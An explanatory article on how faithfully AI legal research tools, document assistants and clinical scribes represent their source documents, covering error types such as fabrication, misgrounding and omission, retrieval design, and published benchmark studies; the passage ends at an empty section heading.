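# How faithful AI systems are to a user's own documents in law and medicine

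## What does it mean for an AI system to be faithful to a document?

A text is faithful to its source to the degree that the source supports every statement in the text and the text does not omit or change anything important from the source. The idea is much older than AI. A law clerk's summary of a deposition should be faithful to the transcript, and a junior doctor's notes on a ward round should be faithful to what happened at the bedside. Faithfulness became an engineering problem when lawyers and clinicians started using AI systems to answer questions about contracts, search legal databases, summarise patients' charts and draft consultation notes. In these cases, the source is whatever document, recording or record the system received or retrieved to work from.

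A good deal of legal and medical work now involves such systems. Bloomberg Law (2026), in *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag*, surveyed more than 700 lawyers and found that 83% use AI at work. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from a national survey that 73% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to draft notes from recorded consultations. Both figures are rough guides. The first covers AI use at work generally, presumably including emails that a lawyer drafts without a source document. The second counts hospitals, so it does not show how many of their clinicians use the tool, or how often.

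### Why fluent text can lack support

All these products run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. The model writes by predicting the next word or part of a word, adding it to the passage, and repeating until it reaches a stopping point. When a lawyer uploads a lease and asks about renewal, the model continues a passage that includes the lease and the question. The lease makes some continuations far more likely than others, but it does not rule the others out. If most leases in the training text gave the tenant a right to renew, the answer can include that right even though this lease does not grant it.

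An AI draft can be unfaithful to its source without the prose showing it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review written for clinicians, points out that developers optimise language models for plausible, coherent text, so a draft note can read smoothly even where its clinical content needs correction. In a trainee's writing, a clumsy paragraph is often where the writer was unsure. That cue is mostly missing from a language model's writing, so the reader has to go back to the source.

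### Three kinds of product

Legal research assistants answer questions about the law by searching a publisher's database of cases, statutes and commentary, then writing an answer with citations from the passages they find. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Thomson Reuters sells such tools under the names Westlaw and CoCounsel. The State Bar of Texas found in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that these were the most widely used legal-specific AI tools among attorneys who use AI. The user typically has not seen the source beforehand and relies on the tool to find it, so the tool can pick the wrong document as well as misreport the right one.

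A second group of assistants works from files that the user supplies, such as a contract, a bundle of court papers or a patient's chart. Some are features of legal software or of the electronic health record. Hospitals in the survey by Richwine and colleagues used AI to write discharge summaries and to condense a chart for the next nursing shift. General chatbots do the same work when someone attaches a file, and ChatGPT was the most widely used AI tool of any kind in the Texas survey. With no file attached and search off, a chatbot answers from its training alone, so its answer can be right or wrong, but there is no document for it to be faithful to. A user who attaches a file could in principle read all of it, but uses the assistant largely to avoid doing so.

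AI scribes work from speech. They capture what both the doctor and the patient say in a consultation and convert it into structured notes and letters, whereas a dictation tool takes down only what the doctor chooses to dictate (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*). The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft. The audio may not be kept. Some products store a recording while others process the sound in real time, according to Kuhn, so a clinician who doubts a sentence in the draft may have only memory to check it against.

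### Faithful and correct

A text is faithful if it accurately represents its source, and correct if what it says is true. People confuse faithfulness with correctness because the two usually occur together, but a text can have either one without the other.

An AI system's output can be faithful to its source and still be false. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes 5 milligrams of a blood pressure drug, but the box at home is marked 10. A draft note that records 5 milligrams is faithful to what she said but gives the wrong dose. Lawyers deal with this problem constantly. An accurate summary of a witness statement has to include any lies in it, and an assistant that quietly corrected them would be useless to someone preparing the cross-examination. Similarly, a summary of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 Supreme Court decision that set the "undue burden" test for abortion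 restrictions, can match the opinion perfectly and still mislead anyone who takes it for current law, because the Court overruled *Casey* in 2022.

A statement can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's chest, hears nothing abnormal and makes no remark, but the AI scribe's draft says "lungs clear". The phrase is true, but nothing in the recording supports it. The model added it because such notes often contain it, and could do the same for a patient whose lungs are not clear. In law, *AI on Trial*, a 2024 article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, distinguishes an incorrect answer, which gets the law or a fact wrong, from a misgrounded one, which describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support the description.

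The article suggests that misgrounding may be even more pernicious than inventing cases. It does seem harder to detect, because someone has to read a real case to discover that it was cited for the wrong point, whereas an invented case can be exposed just by looking it up. It is less clear that misgrounding does more harm, since a lawyer who relies on a correct proposition with a bad citation still has the law right. The worry is greatest when the reader is using the citation to decide whether to believe the proposition.

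It is also important to define the source carefully, especially for scribes. A scribe works from an audio recording, and much of what happens in a consultation makes no sound. If a patient points to her left knee and says only that it hurts "here", a draft that doesn't say which knee is faithful to the recording but incomplete as a record of the visit. An evaluator who compares the draft with a transcript would find no fault, even though clinicians care about the visit.

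For law, some researchers think that faithfulness to a cited document is too narrow a target. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, propose asking whether the authority warrants the claim. On their definition the authority must

- exist,
- support the proposition,
- apply in the legal context at hand,
- be current on the date of the analysis, and
- have the status that the system gives it, so that a dissent, say, does not pass for binding law.

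Faithfulness covers the second condition and part of the last. The others generally require knowledge from outside the document.

In their main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An assistant answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That provision does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals, but the next one, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. It would be faithful to say "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit," but "you have 30 days" claims more than the cited provision supports. A litigant who reads that answer on day 40 may abandon an appeal that is still open.

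### Four errors on one contract clause

An invented clause from a software contract is enough to show the main ways in which an output can depart from its source.

> 12.1 Either party may end this agreement by giving the other 60 days' written notice.
>
> 12.2 The Customer may not give notice during the first twelve months.
>
> 12.3 If the Customer ends this agreement, it shall pay a fee equal to two months' charges.
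>
> 12.4 The Supplier shall return the Customer's data within 30 days after this agreement ends.

The customer's lawyer uploads the contract and asks how the customer can get out of it, and what happens afterwards.

*Fabrication* is content with no basis in any source. For example, the assistant might write "The customer must send its notice by registered post" when the contract has no rule about post. The sentence sounds right because many other contracts do have such a rule. An invented court decision is also a fabrication, as is an examination finding that nobody mentioned.

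A *contradiction* is a statement that is false according to the source. For example, "The customer must give 30 days' notice" conflicts with clause 12.1. The mistake is easy to miss because the number 30 does appear in clause 12.4, where it refers to something else.

*Misgrounding* means citing a real source for something that is not in it. For example, an AI system might write, "The supplier must delete the customer's data within 30 days (clause 12.4)." Clause 12.4 exists and sets a 30-day limit, but it requires the supplier to return the data, not delete it, so the supplier could comply and still keep a copy. The Stanford article uses the term only for correct statements whose citations don't support them. A broader sense that includes false statements like this one is more useful for contracts and medical charts, where the cited page is usually the only authority on the point.

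An *omission* leaves out something in the source that the reader needs. The statement "The customer can end the agreement by giving 60 days' written notice and paying a fee of two months' charges" is accurate, but it leaves out clause 12.2, so a customer in month four would wrongly believe that it can leave now. Whether a gap counts as an omission depends on the question. If the lawyer had asked only about the supplier's duties, leaving out clause 12.2 would not be an omission.

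A reader can find the first three errors by checking each sentence of the output against the source. The registered post has no basis in the source, and the notice period and the data clause don't match it. To find the fourth, an omission, the reader has to go through the source and decide what the output should have included, which is the reading that the assistant was meant to save.

Drafts based on consultations contain the same errors. Kuhn describes drafts that record a symptom the patient denied, which is a contradiction, and drafts that omit a pertinent negative, meaning a symptom whose absence helps to exclude a diagnosis. The system may also assign words to the wrong person, an error that cannot occur with a contract. A doctor's question about chest pain becomes the patient's complaint, or a father's heart attack becomes the patient's own. Of the four categories, this is closest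 to misgrounding, because someone did say the words but the draft attaches them to the wrong person.

Some sentences are harder to classify, such as "The customer cannot leave until about fourteen months after the start." Clause 12 never states this, but it follows from 12.1 and 12.2, which together bar the customer from giving notice for twelve months and then require 60 days' notice. Taranukhin and Shwartz would call this inferential support. They distinguish it from direct support, where the source states the proposition outright, and partial support, where the source backs only a narrower claim, as in the appeal example. They have another label for a source that is on topic but doesn't address the claim. A strict checker would mark the fourteen-month sentence as unsupported, though a lawyer would probably find it useful.

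People commonly call most of this *hallucination*, but the word has no settled meaning. Some use it only for inventions. Stanford HAI uses it for both incorrect and misgrounded answers, and Taranukhin and Shwartz call the invention of cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". A figure for hallucinations therefore means little without a definition of the term.

### Two error rates

The claim-level error rate is the share of single statements that the source does not support.

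The answer-level error rate is the share of whole answers or notes that contain at least one such statement.

Claim-level and answer-level error rates can differ widely. If ten consultation notes contain twenty statements each, and four of the 200 statements are unsupported, the claim-level rate is 2%. The answer-level rate is 40% if the four errors fall in four different notes, but 10% if they all fall in one. In the first case, a vendor could report 2% and a critic 40% for the same notes, and both would be accurate. Longer notes are also more likely to contain an error. If every statement carried an independent 2% risk, a note of *n* statements would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 33% for twenty statements and 64% for fifty.

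Both rates count every error equally, so a wrong room number counts as much as a wrong dose. Taranukhin and Shwartz address this by counting only consequential claims, meaning those whose truth or falsity would plausibly change what the user does, such as claims about a deadline, a duty or a decision to seek professional help. Omissions are harder to include because they leave no statement to mark as unsupported. To count them, an evaluator must first list the information in the source that the reader needed, and two competent evaluators may well produce different lists.

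## How do these assistants work from a document, and where do errors enter?

Most assistants that answer from documents work in stages. Software converts the file to plain text and splits it into passages. When the user asks a question, a search finds the passages that seem to match it, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. AI scribes start with speech recognition and usually skip the search, because the transcript of one visit is short enough for the model to process all at once. Each stage works only from the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can reach the finished text without any sign that something went wrong.

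### From file or voice to text

A contract saved from a word processor converts to text almost perfectly. A scan is less reliable, because the software has to recognise letters in an image. If the parties to a lease crossed out the printed rent and wrote in a new one by hand, the extracted text may contain only the printed figure, and the assistant will report that figure with a correct page number.

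Speech leaves more room for error. Kuhn explains that speech recognition chooses words based partly on the sound and partly on which words tend to occur together. Noise, overlapping voices, accents and specialist vocabulary can make several transcriptions plausible. A recogniser might turn "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, into "hydralazine", which lowers blood pressure. The model that drafts the note receives the transcript, not the audio, so a note that lists hydralazine would misreport the visit, but comparing it with the transcript would not reveal the error. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits that found poorer transcription for Black patients than for White patients, though it tested only speech recognition, not complete scribe products.

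### Cutting the text into passages

The software has to cut long documents into passages before it can search them. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) describe a typical arrangement in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*. Their systems cut legal texts into passages of 600 tokens, or roughly 450 English words (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighbouring passages share 120 tokens, so a sentence on a boundary usually appears whole in at least one of them.

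The overlap doesn't help when a rule and its exception are far apart. In the software contract from the previous section, clause 12.1 lets either party leave on 60 days' notice, and clause 12.2 stops the customer from giving notice in the first year. If the drafter had put that restriction in a schedule thirty pages later, a search for "ending the agreement" could easily return 12.1 alone. The answer "60 days' notice" would then be faithful to the passage but not to the contract.

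One remedy is to search small passages but give the model the whole document that each one came from, which makes the input longer. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested a version of this on patient records, replacing each retrieved passage with the full clinical note that contained it.

### Searching by keyword or by meaning

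A keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard method, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A meaning-based search, or dense retrieval, uses a model to convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

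A keyword search for "heart attack" can miss a chart entry that says "MI". Meaning-based search handles synonyms better but can return a passage on the right topic that contains the wrong rule. For example, Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, to report a data breach to the regulator. Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people "without undue delay" and sets no number of hours. Someone who asks how quickly the company must tell its customers may get an answer based on Article 33 instead of Article 34.

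The better search method seems to depend on the documents. On the GDPR, Das and colleagues found that the passages from keyword search contained 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for meaning-based search. On patient records, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) found in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* that meaning-based search consistently beat BM25, a keyword method. A plausible reason is that people who draft statutes repeat defined terms exactly, while clinicians write the same diagnosis in many ways.

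### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The model receives an instruction, the question and the retrieved passages, and writes a continuation. If the passages lack a detail that such answers normally include, the model may supply a plausible one.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) shows how plausible a model's invented contract details can be, although it was not a study of errors. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked lay people, practising lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88% of the time. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when it was unusual, which was still better than any human group. Arbel and Hoffman see this as a possible tool for judges who must fill a gap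 in a contract. But if a lawyer uses a model to find out what a contract contains, an invented detail will usually match what the parties would have written, so spot checks will tend to reassure. The detail is most likely to be wrong where the deal is unusual, and unusual terms are often why the client wants a lawyer to read the contract.

Some assistants add a citation as they write each sentence. Others finish the answer first, and a separate step then looks for a passage that resembles each sentence. A passage can resemble a sentence without supporting it. For the sentence "The company must tell affected customers within 72 hours", the matching step would probably pick Article 33, which mentions the company, the breach and the 72 hours. The article is real and on topic, but it is about notifying the regulator, so the result is misgrounding. Citations added during writing can also be wrong,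 because the model predicts them in the same way as the rest of the text.

### The Luxembourg study

A researcher can see how much each stage contributes by swapping one component and keeping the others fixed. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli did this in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026), testing eight systems that combined two retrievers with four language models. The retrievers were BM25 and E5, which searches by meaning. The models were GPT-4 (specifically GPT-4o), GPT-5 and two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model received the ten best passages for every question.

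The systems answered 317 questions, 149 on the GDPR in English and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code in French. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them. An automatic checker split each response into single claims and tested each one. The table gives the claim-level and answer-level error rates in percent.

| Search | Model | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
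|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Keyword | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Keyword | Mixtral | 3.4 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 41.1 |
| Keyword | Llama | 4.6 | 29.5 | 17.9 | 45.8 |
| Meaning | GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 4.9 | 22.0 |
| Meaning | GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Meaning | Mixtral | 4.7 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Meaning | Llama | 9.5 | 48.3 | 11.2 | 32.1 |

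GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, with unsupported claims in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil-code answers. Across all the systems, most faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim, but one civil-code answer from GPT-5 with meaning-based search contained nine.

When meaning-based search replaced keyword search, the share of GDPR answers containing an error rose from 20.1% to 36.2% for GPT-5 but fell from 30.9% to 20.1% for GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's improvement came from giving shorter answers, which averaged 6.9 claims instead of 13.5 and so had fewer chances to contain an error. Its error rate per claim hardly changed. GPT-5's answers also shrank by about half, yet its error rate per claim nearly quadrupled.

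This is probably because GPT-5 filled the gaps that the poorer search left. With meaning-based search, the share of its GDPR claims that were correct but absent from the retrieved passages rose from 1.6% to 8.6%. These claims are still unfaithful to the source, but the table omits them because it counts only claims that neither the passages nor the reference answer supports. With them included, about 14% of what GPT-5 wrote about the GDPR after a meaning-based search had no support in the passages.

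Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. On the civil code, keyword search found about 65% of the needed points in the runs with Llama and Mixtral but about 90% in the runs with GPT-4 and GPT-5. Search happens before the model writes anything, so the choice of model should barely affect it. Something else probably differed between those runs, and the high civil-code rates for Llama and Mixtral with keyword search may be partly due to worse passages.

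The study's separate rates for claims that contradict the source deserve little weight. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the checker flagged a contradiction in 16.6% of answers, twice the share with any unsupported claim. When Das and colleagues compared the checker with a legal expert, only 2.6% of the contradictions it flagged in the GDPR material were real.

Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems, leaving out Mixtral, on 142 new questions from an outside legal expert, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code. GPT-4 with meaning-based search now did best, with unsupported claims in 4.2% of GDPR answers and 8.5% of civil-code answers. The rates for GPT-5 with keyword search rose to 22.5% and 33.8%. Das and colleagues read the results as broadly confirming their benchmark rankings. That seems right about Llama's overall weakness, but the system that looked best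 on the benchmark did no better on the new civil-code questions than Llama with meaning-based search, so a firm that chose a product from the benchmark results could have chosen badly.

All four models are older than those now on sale, and the newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The systems were also laboratory builds rather than commercial research tools, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a lawyer would get today. The retriever's effect is more likely to last, because even a much better model cannot use a passage that the search did not return.

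### Why false-premise questions did badly

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. One example from the study asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards "to a public registry for transparency", which the GDPR does not require.

Every stage of the pipeline makes this kind of question harder to answer. The search returns passages about assessments, safeguards and transparency because the question contains those words and ideas. No passage is likely to state that there is no public registry, since statutes rarely list the duties they do not impose. The model then has to infer from ten extracts that the law contains no such rule. Because the text it is continuing assumes the rule exists, it is easier for the model to describe how the registry works.

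Only 13 of the original 317 questions had a false premise, too few to show much, and GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims on them. The outside expert wrote many more, including 26 about the GDPR, and all six systems did worse on those 26 than on general research questions. GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 30.8% of its answers to them, compared with 15.6% for general research. The pattern was weaker on the civil code, where GPT-4 did slightly better on false-premise questions than on general ones.

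A lawyer can remove the premise by asking "Does the GDPR require a public registry?" This probably helps, but the search will return much the same passages, and the model must still work out that the requirement is absent.

### Reading the whole file instead

Newer models accept very long inputs, so an assistant can skip the search and give the model the entire file, which engineers call long-context prompting. The model then has both the rule in clause 12.1 and the exception in the distant schedule, but no search has narrowed the text, so the model must find the relevant sentence itself.

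*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on 162 questions about three industrial machines, using two small versions of GPT-5.4. With all three manuals in the input, 73.1% of answers were correct, compared with 65.4% with meaning-based search. Including all the manuals used 26 times as many tokens per question, and the user pays for those tokens again with each new question.

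Results were different for patient records. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to Stanford's hospital. The median patient had about 400 earlier notes. The models received either as many of the most recent notes as would fit or notes chosen by a meaning-based search. The researchers scored each response by the share of facts it included from a clinician-checked reference answer. The highest score was 78%, from Claude Opus 4.7 reading recent notes. Across the models, however, searching matched or beat reading recent notes and used 69% fewer tokens.

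File size helps reconcile the two results. Three manuals fit into one input, but many patients' records are too long. For 63 of the Stanford questions, some of the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back. GPT 5.4 failed on a question about how doctors had first managed a patient's atrial fibrillation, because the old note was outside the input. A single contract will normally fit, so reading the whole file is a more attractive option for contracts.

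Models also missed notes that were in the input, so size is not the only problem. When Claude Opus 4.7 read a patient's recent notes and was asked for the latest bone marrow biopsy, it contradicted itself about whether one existed. It found the report when a search had picked out the relevant documents. Cahoon and colleagues blame duplicated text and unclear dates. Clinicians often copy old notes into new ones, so a chart can repeat one finding dozens of times next to later findings that differ.

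The way models weigh their input helps to explain this. A model assigns every token a score for relevance to what it is writing, and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. If the evidence has score *s* and the other tokens have scores *sⱼ*, the evidence receives

share = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*sⱼ*)).

Attention weights depend exponentially on token scores, so even thousands of irrelevant tokens take very little attention from the evidence if their scores are low. But a single other token with the same score as the evidence cuts the evidence's share to half or less.

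Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a small model still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When the filler was replaced with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. The test is harder than real life because nothing in the text distinguishes the true code from the others, while a superseded clause or an old prescription normally has a date. Liu also used only small models for this task. Even so, the result is consistent with the problems with charts, and it suggests that removing outdated drafts from a file matters more than shortening it.

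Length alone may still reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models got worse at solving problems as the input grew, even when they could retrieve the needed facts. Some of its evidence came from tests that hid the extra text from the model but kept the distance it created. Liu repeated this and found that hidden filler lowered accuracy on the code-finding task by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it, so the artificial gap probably caused the drop. This objection applies more to finding a fact than to reasoning from it. In Liu's tests, visible blank space did lower a small model's scores on exam questions.

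A third design lets the model run its own searches, read the results and search again. Cahoon and colleagues found that this did no better than a single meaning-based search, and it fell furthest behind on questions that needed facts from several visits. Their version could search only by keyword, so one with better search tools might perform better.

### When the document contradicts the model's training

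A model given the right passage still has what it learned in training, and the two can conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict. When a lawyer is reading an unusual contract, the model should follow the contract. But if a doctor's chart contains a tenfold dosing error, a summary that repeats the dose without comment is dangerous, even though it is faithful to the chart.

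Experiments suggest that models mostly follow the document. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions about medical treatments together with reports of clinical trials. They replaced the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an object such as a SIM card, or a poison such as mustard gas. The models often answered that the effect was uncertain when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they largely accepted the results and confidently described the benefits. One model rationalised the SIM card in its reasoning as a flat and possibly absorbable material. Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little.

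Training has more influence when the input leaves open which rule applies. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which statutory provisions governed them. China replaced several older statutes with a Civil Code in 2021, but the earlier law still governs many events from before then. All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old law. The same models could usually tell which version of the law a provision came from, so lack of knowledge was not the main cause. A hint to consider timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 13% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to 10% or slightly more.

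Supplying the right text works better than relying on the model to recall it. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used a language model to generate 312 questions whose answers depend on changes in German statutes, and experts checked them. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. The objection is valid because the rule changed on 1 January 2025. Before then, it would have required a signed letter. Models that answered from training did very badly on changes made after their training ended. Results improved substantially when the system extracted the date of the events and retrieved only the versions of the law in force on that date. Ordinary web search was erratic and tended to favour current law even when the events were old.

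The same deference to supplied text causes errors when the text is out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which outdated documents led a model to change correct answers to wrong ones. It also cites a test in which models had to work out a statute's current wording from the original and its amendments. They produced the exact text in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% with a chain of them. A model has to do the same work when a user uploads an agreement with four amendments, even if the user asks only about the notice period.

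## How often do legal research tools misstate the law or their sources?

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, launched AI research assistants between October 2023 and January 2024. Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation and marketed it as a way to keep the assistants from inventing law. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company offered clear evidence for these claims at the time.

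Vendors' promises about hallucination were also unclear. One Thomson Reuters executive apparently used the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible answer that is completely false. LexisNexis seems to have meant that its links led to real documents. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, even when the case is irrelevant.

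### The Stanford and Yale study

Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, ran the first preregistered test of these products. They filed their questions with a public registry in March 2024, before the main tests, so that they could not choose them based on the results. They tested three commercial tools that spring, and a law journal published the study in April 2025.

Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, searched a similar range of material. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers also put the questions to GPT-4, which answered from its training without searching.

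There were 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam
- 70 on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels

The researchers graded the answers by hand. They called an answer *accurate* if it was correct and cited valid authority for its key propositions. They called it *hallucinated* if it contained any false information or cited a source that did not support what it said. They called it *incomplete* if the tool refused to answer, or answered correctly but without citations. These labels mix correctness with faithfulness, because an accurate summary of an overruled case counted as a hallucination if the tool presented it as current law.

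A fourth grader, working only from the written instructions, re-graded a random sample of 48 answers and gave the same final label to 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The study's kappa, which measures agreement between graders after correcting for chance, was 0.77, implying chance agreement of about 37%. That kappa is good for legal grading, but a difference of two or three points between products still means little.

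| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, but most of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

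GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But it also answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters tools, which were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 when they did answer. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its error rate. The study supports the vendors' claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations, at least for Lexis+ AI, but not the claim that it nearly eliminates them.

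Westlaw's answers were longer than Lexis+ AI's, which left more room for error. If every word carried the same small risk, and a 219-word answer had a 17% chance of containing at least one error, a 350-word answer would have a chance of 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%. On that rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap in error rates between the two tools.

Every tool handled questions with false premises well except Ask Practical Law AI, which mostly refused to answer. Accuracy was highest on these questions, but in the Luxembourg study false premises generally made answers worse. Grading may explain part of the difference, because Magesh and colleagues gave credit for refusals that mentioned finding no relevant sources, but only on false-premise questions.

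### How a real citation carries a false statement

Someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool correctly cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by a federal court in Virginia, but described it as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions. The search probably matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the order of about 900 words.

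Judge Brinkema wrote the order. It was not notable either, since the court never published it and only one decision outside the case's own history has cited it. The link leads to a real case, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense LexisNexis seems to have intended.

In the second example, the search found a relevant case, but the model attributed a party's statement to the court. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in Second Life, an online virtual world. The cited page contains almost those words, but the court was describing an announcement by Linden, the defendant, and took no such position itself. An AI scribe makes the same kind of mistake when it records a doctor's question as a patient's complaint. A lawyer who searched the opinion for the phrase would find it, and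 would have to read the surrounding sentence to see the error.

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) use the Stanford results to argue that a link to a source does not by itself make an answer checkable in practice. The lawyer still has to work out whether the passage is the court's ruling or a passing remark, and whether it is still good law.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing anything, so users had no citation to check. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point, and the researchers never saw the tool cite a flagged case in their sample. But in one answer, about when a court may decide legal and equitable issues together, it included an exception from a Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers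 suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out those to flagged cases. If so, this safeguard against bad law removed citations from the statements most likely to be wrong.

The main cause of error differed between products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and errors in reasoning contributed to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. A better language model would therefore probably have helped Westlaw more, while Lexis+ AI needed better search.

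### The vendors' objections

For the first version of the study, in May 2024, the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's research tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawSites (2024), a legal technology news site, reported that others questioned the study's methods and fairness, and that Stanford would extend the study.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. They ran the questions on it in late May, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools. They also rechecked every answer they had labelled a hallucination, which changed the results very little. For instance, Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy rose from 19% to 20%.

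Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower error rate, according to *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research site LLRX. That rate is hard to weigh without knowing the test questions and what counted as an error. The same applies to a claim on a more recent Thomson Reuters marketing page, which gives "95%+ accuracy rates" for AI built on curated legal databases.

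A better objection is that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues chose them to be difficult and did not present the error rates as estimates for everyday use. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. The results disprove the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, but they don't show that one in six ordinary answers from Lexis+ AI was wrong.

The products have also changed since the tests. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon afterward, saying it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be hallucination-free. LLRX dates Lexis+ AI's successor, Protégé, to January 2025 and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel Legal to August 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, Thomson Reuters opened early access in mid-2026 to a completely rebuilt version of CoCounsel, which it promotes mainly for verification.

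Newer products do not always make fewer errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

There is also some evidence from practice, though not enough to estimate a rate. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views, one lawyer reported that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite real cases that do not support the stated principle. In the lawyer's example, an answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity cited a case that did not support it. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found false quotations attributed to real authorities in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel (*United States v. Farris*).

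### The Vals study of October 2025

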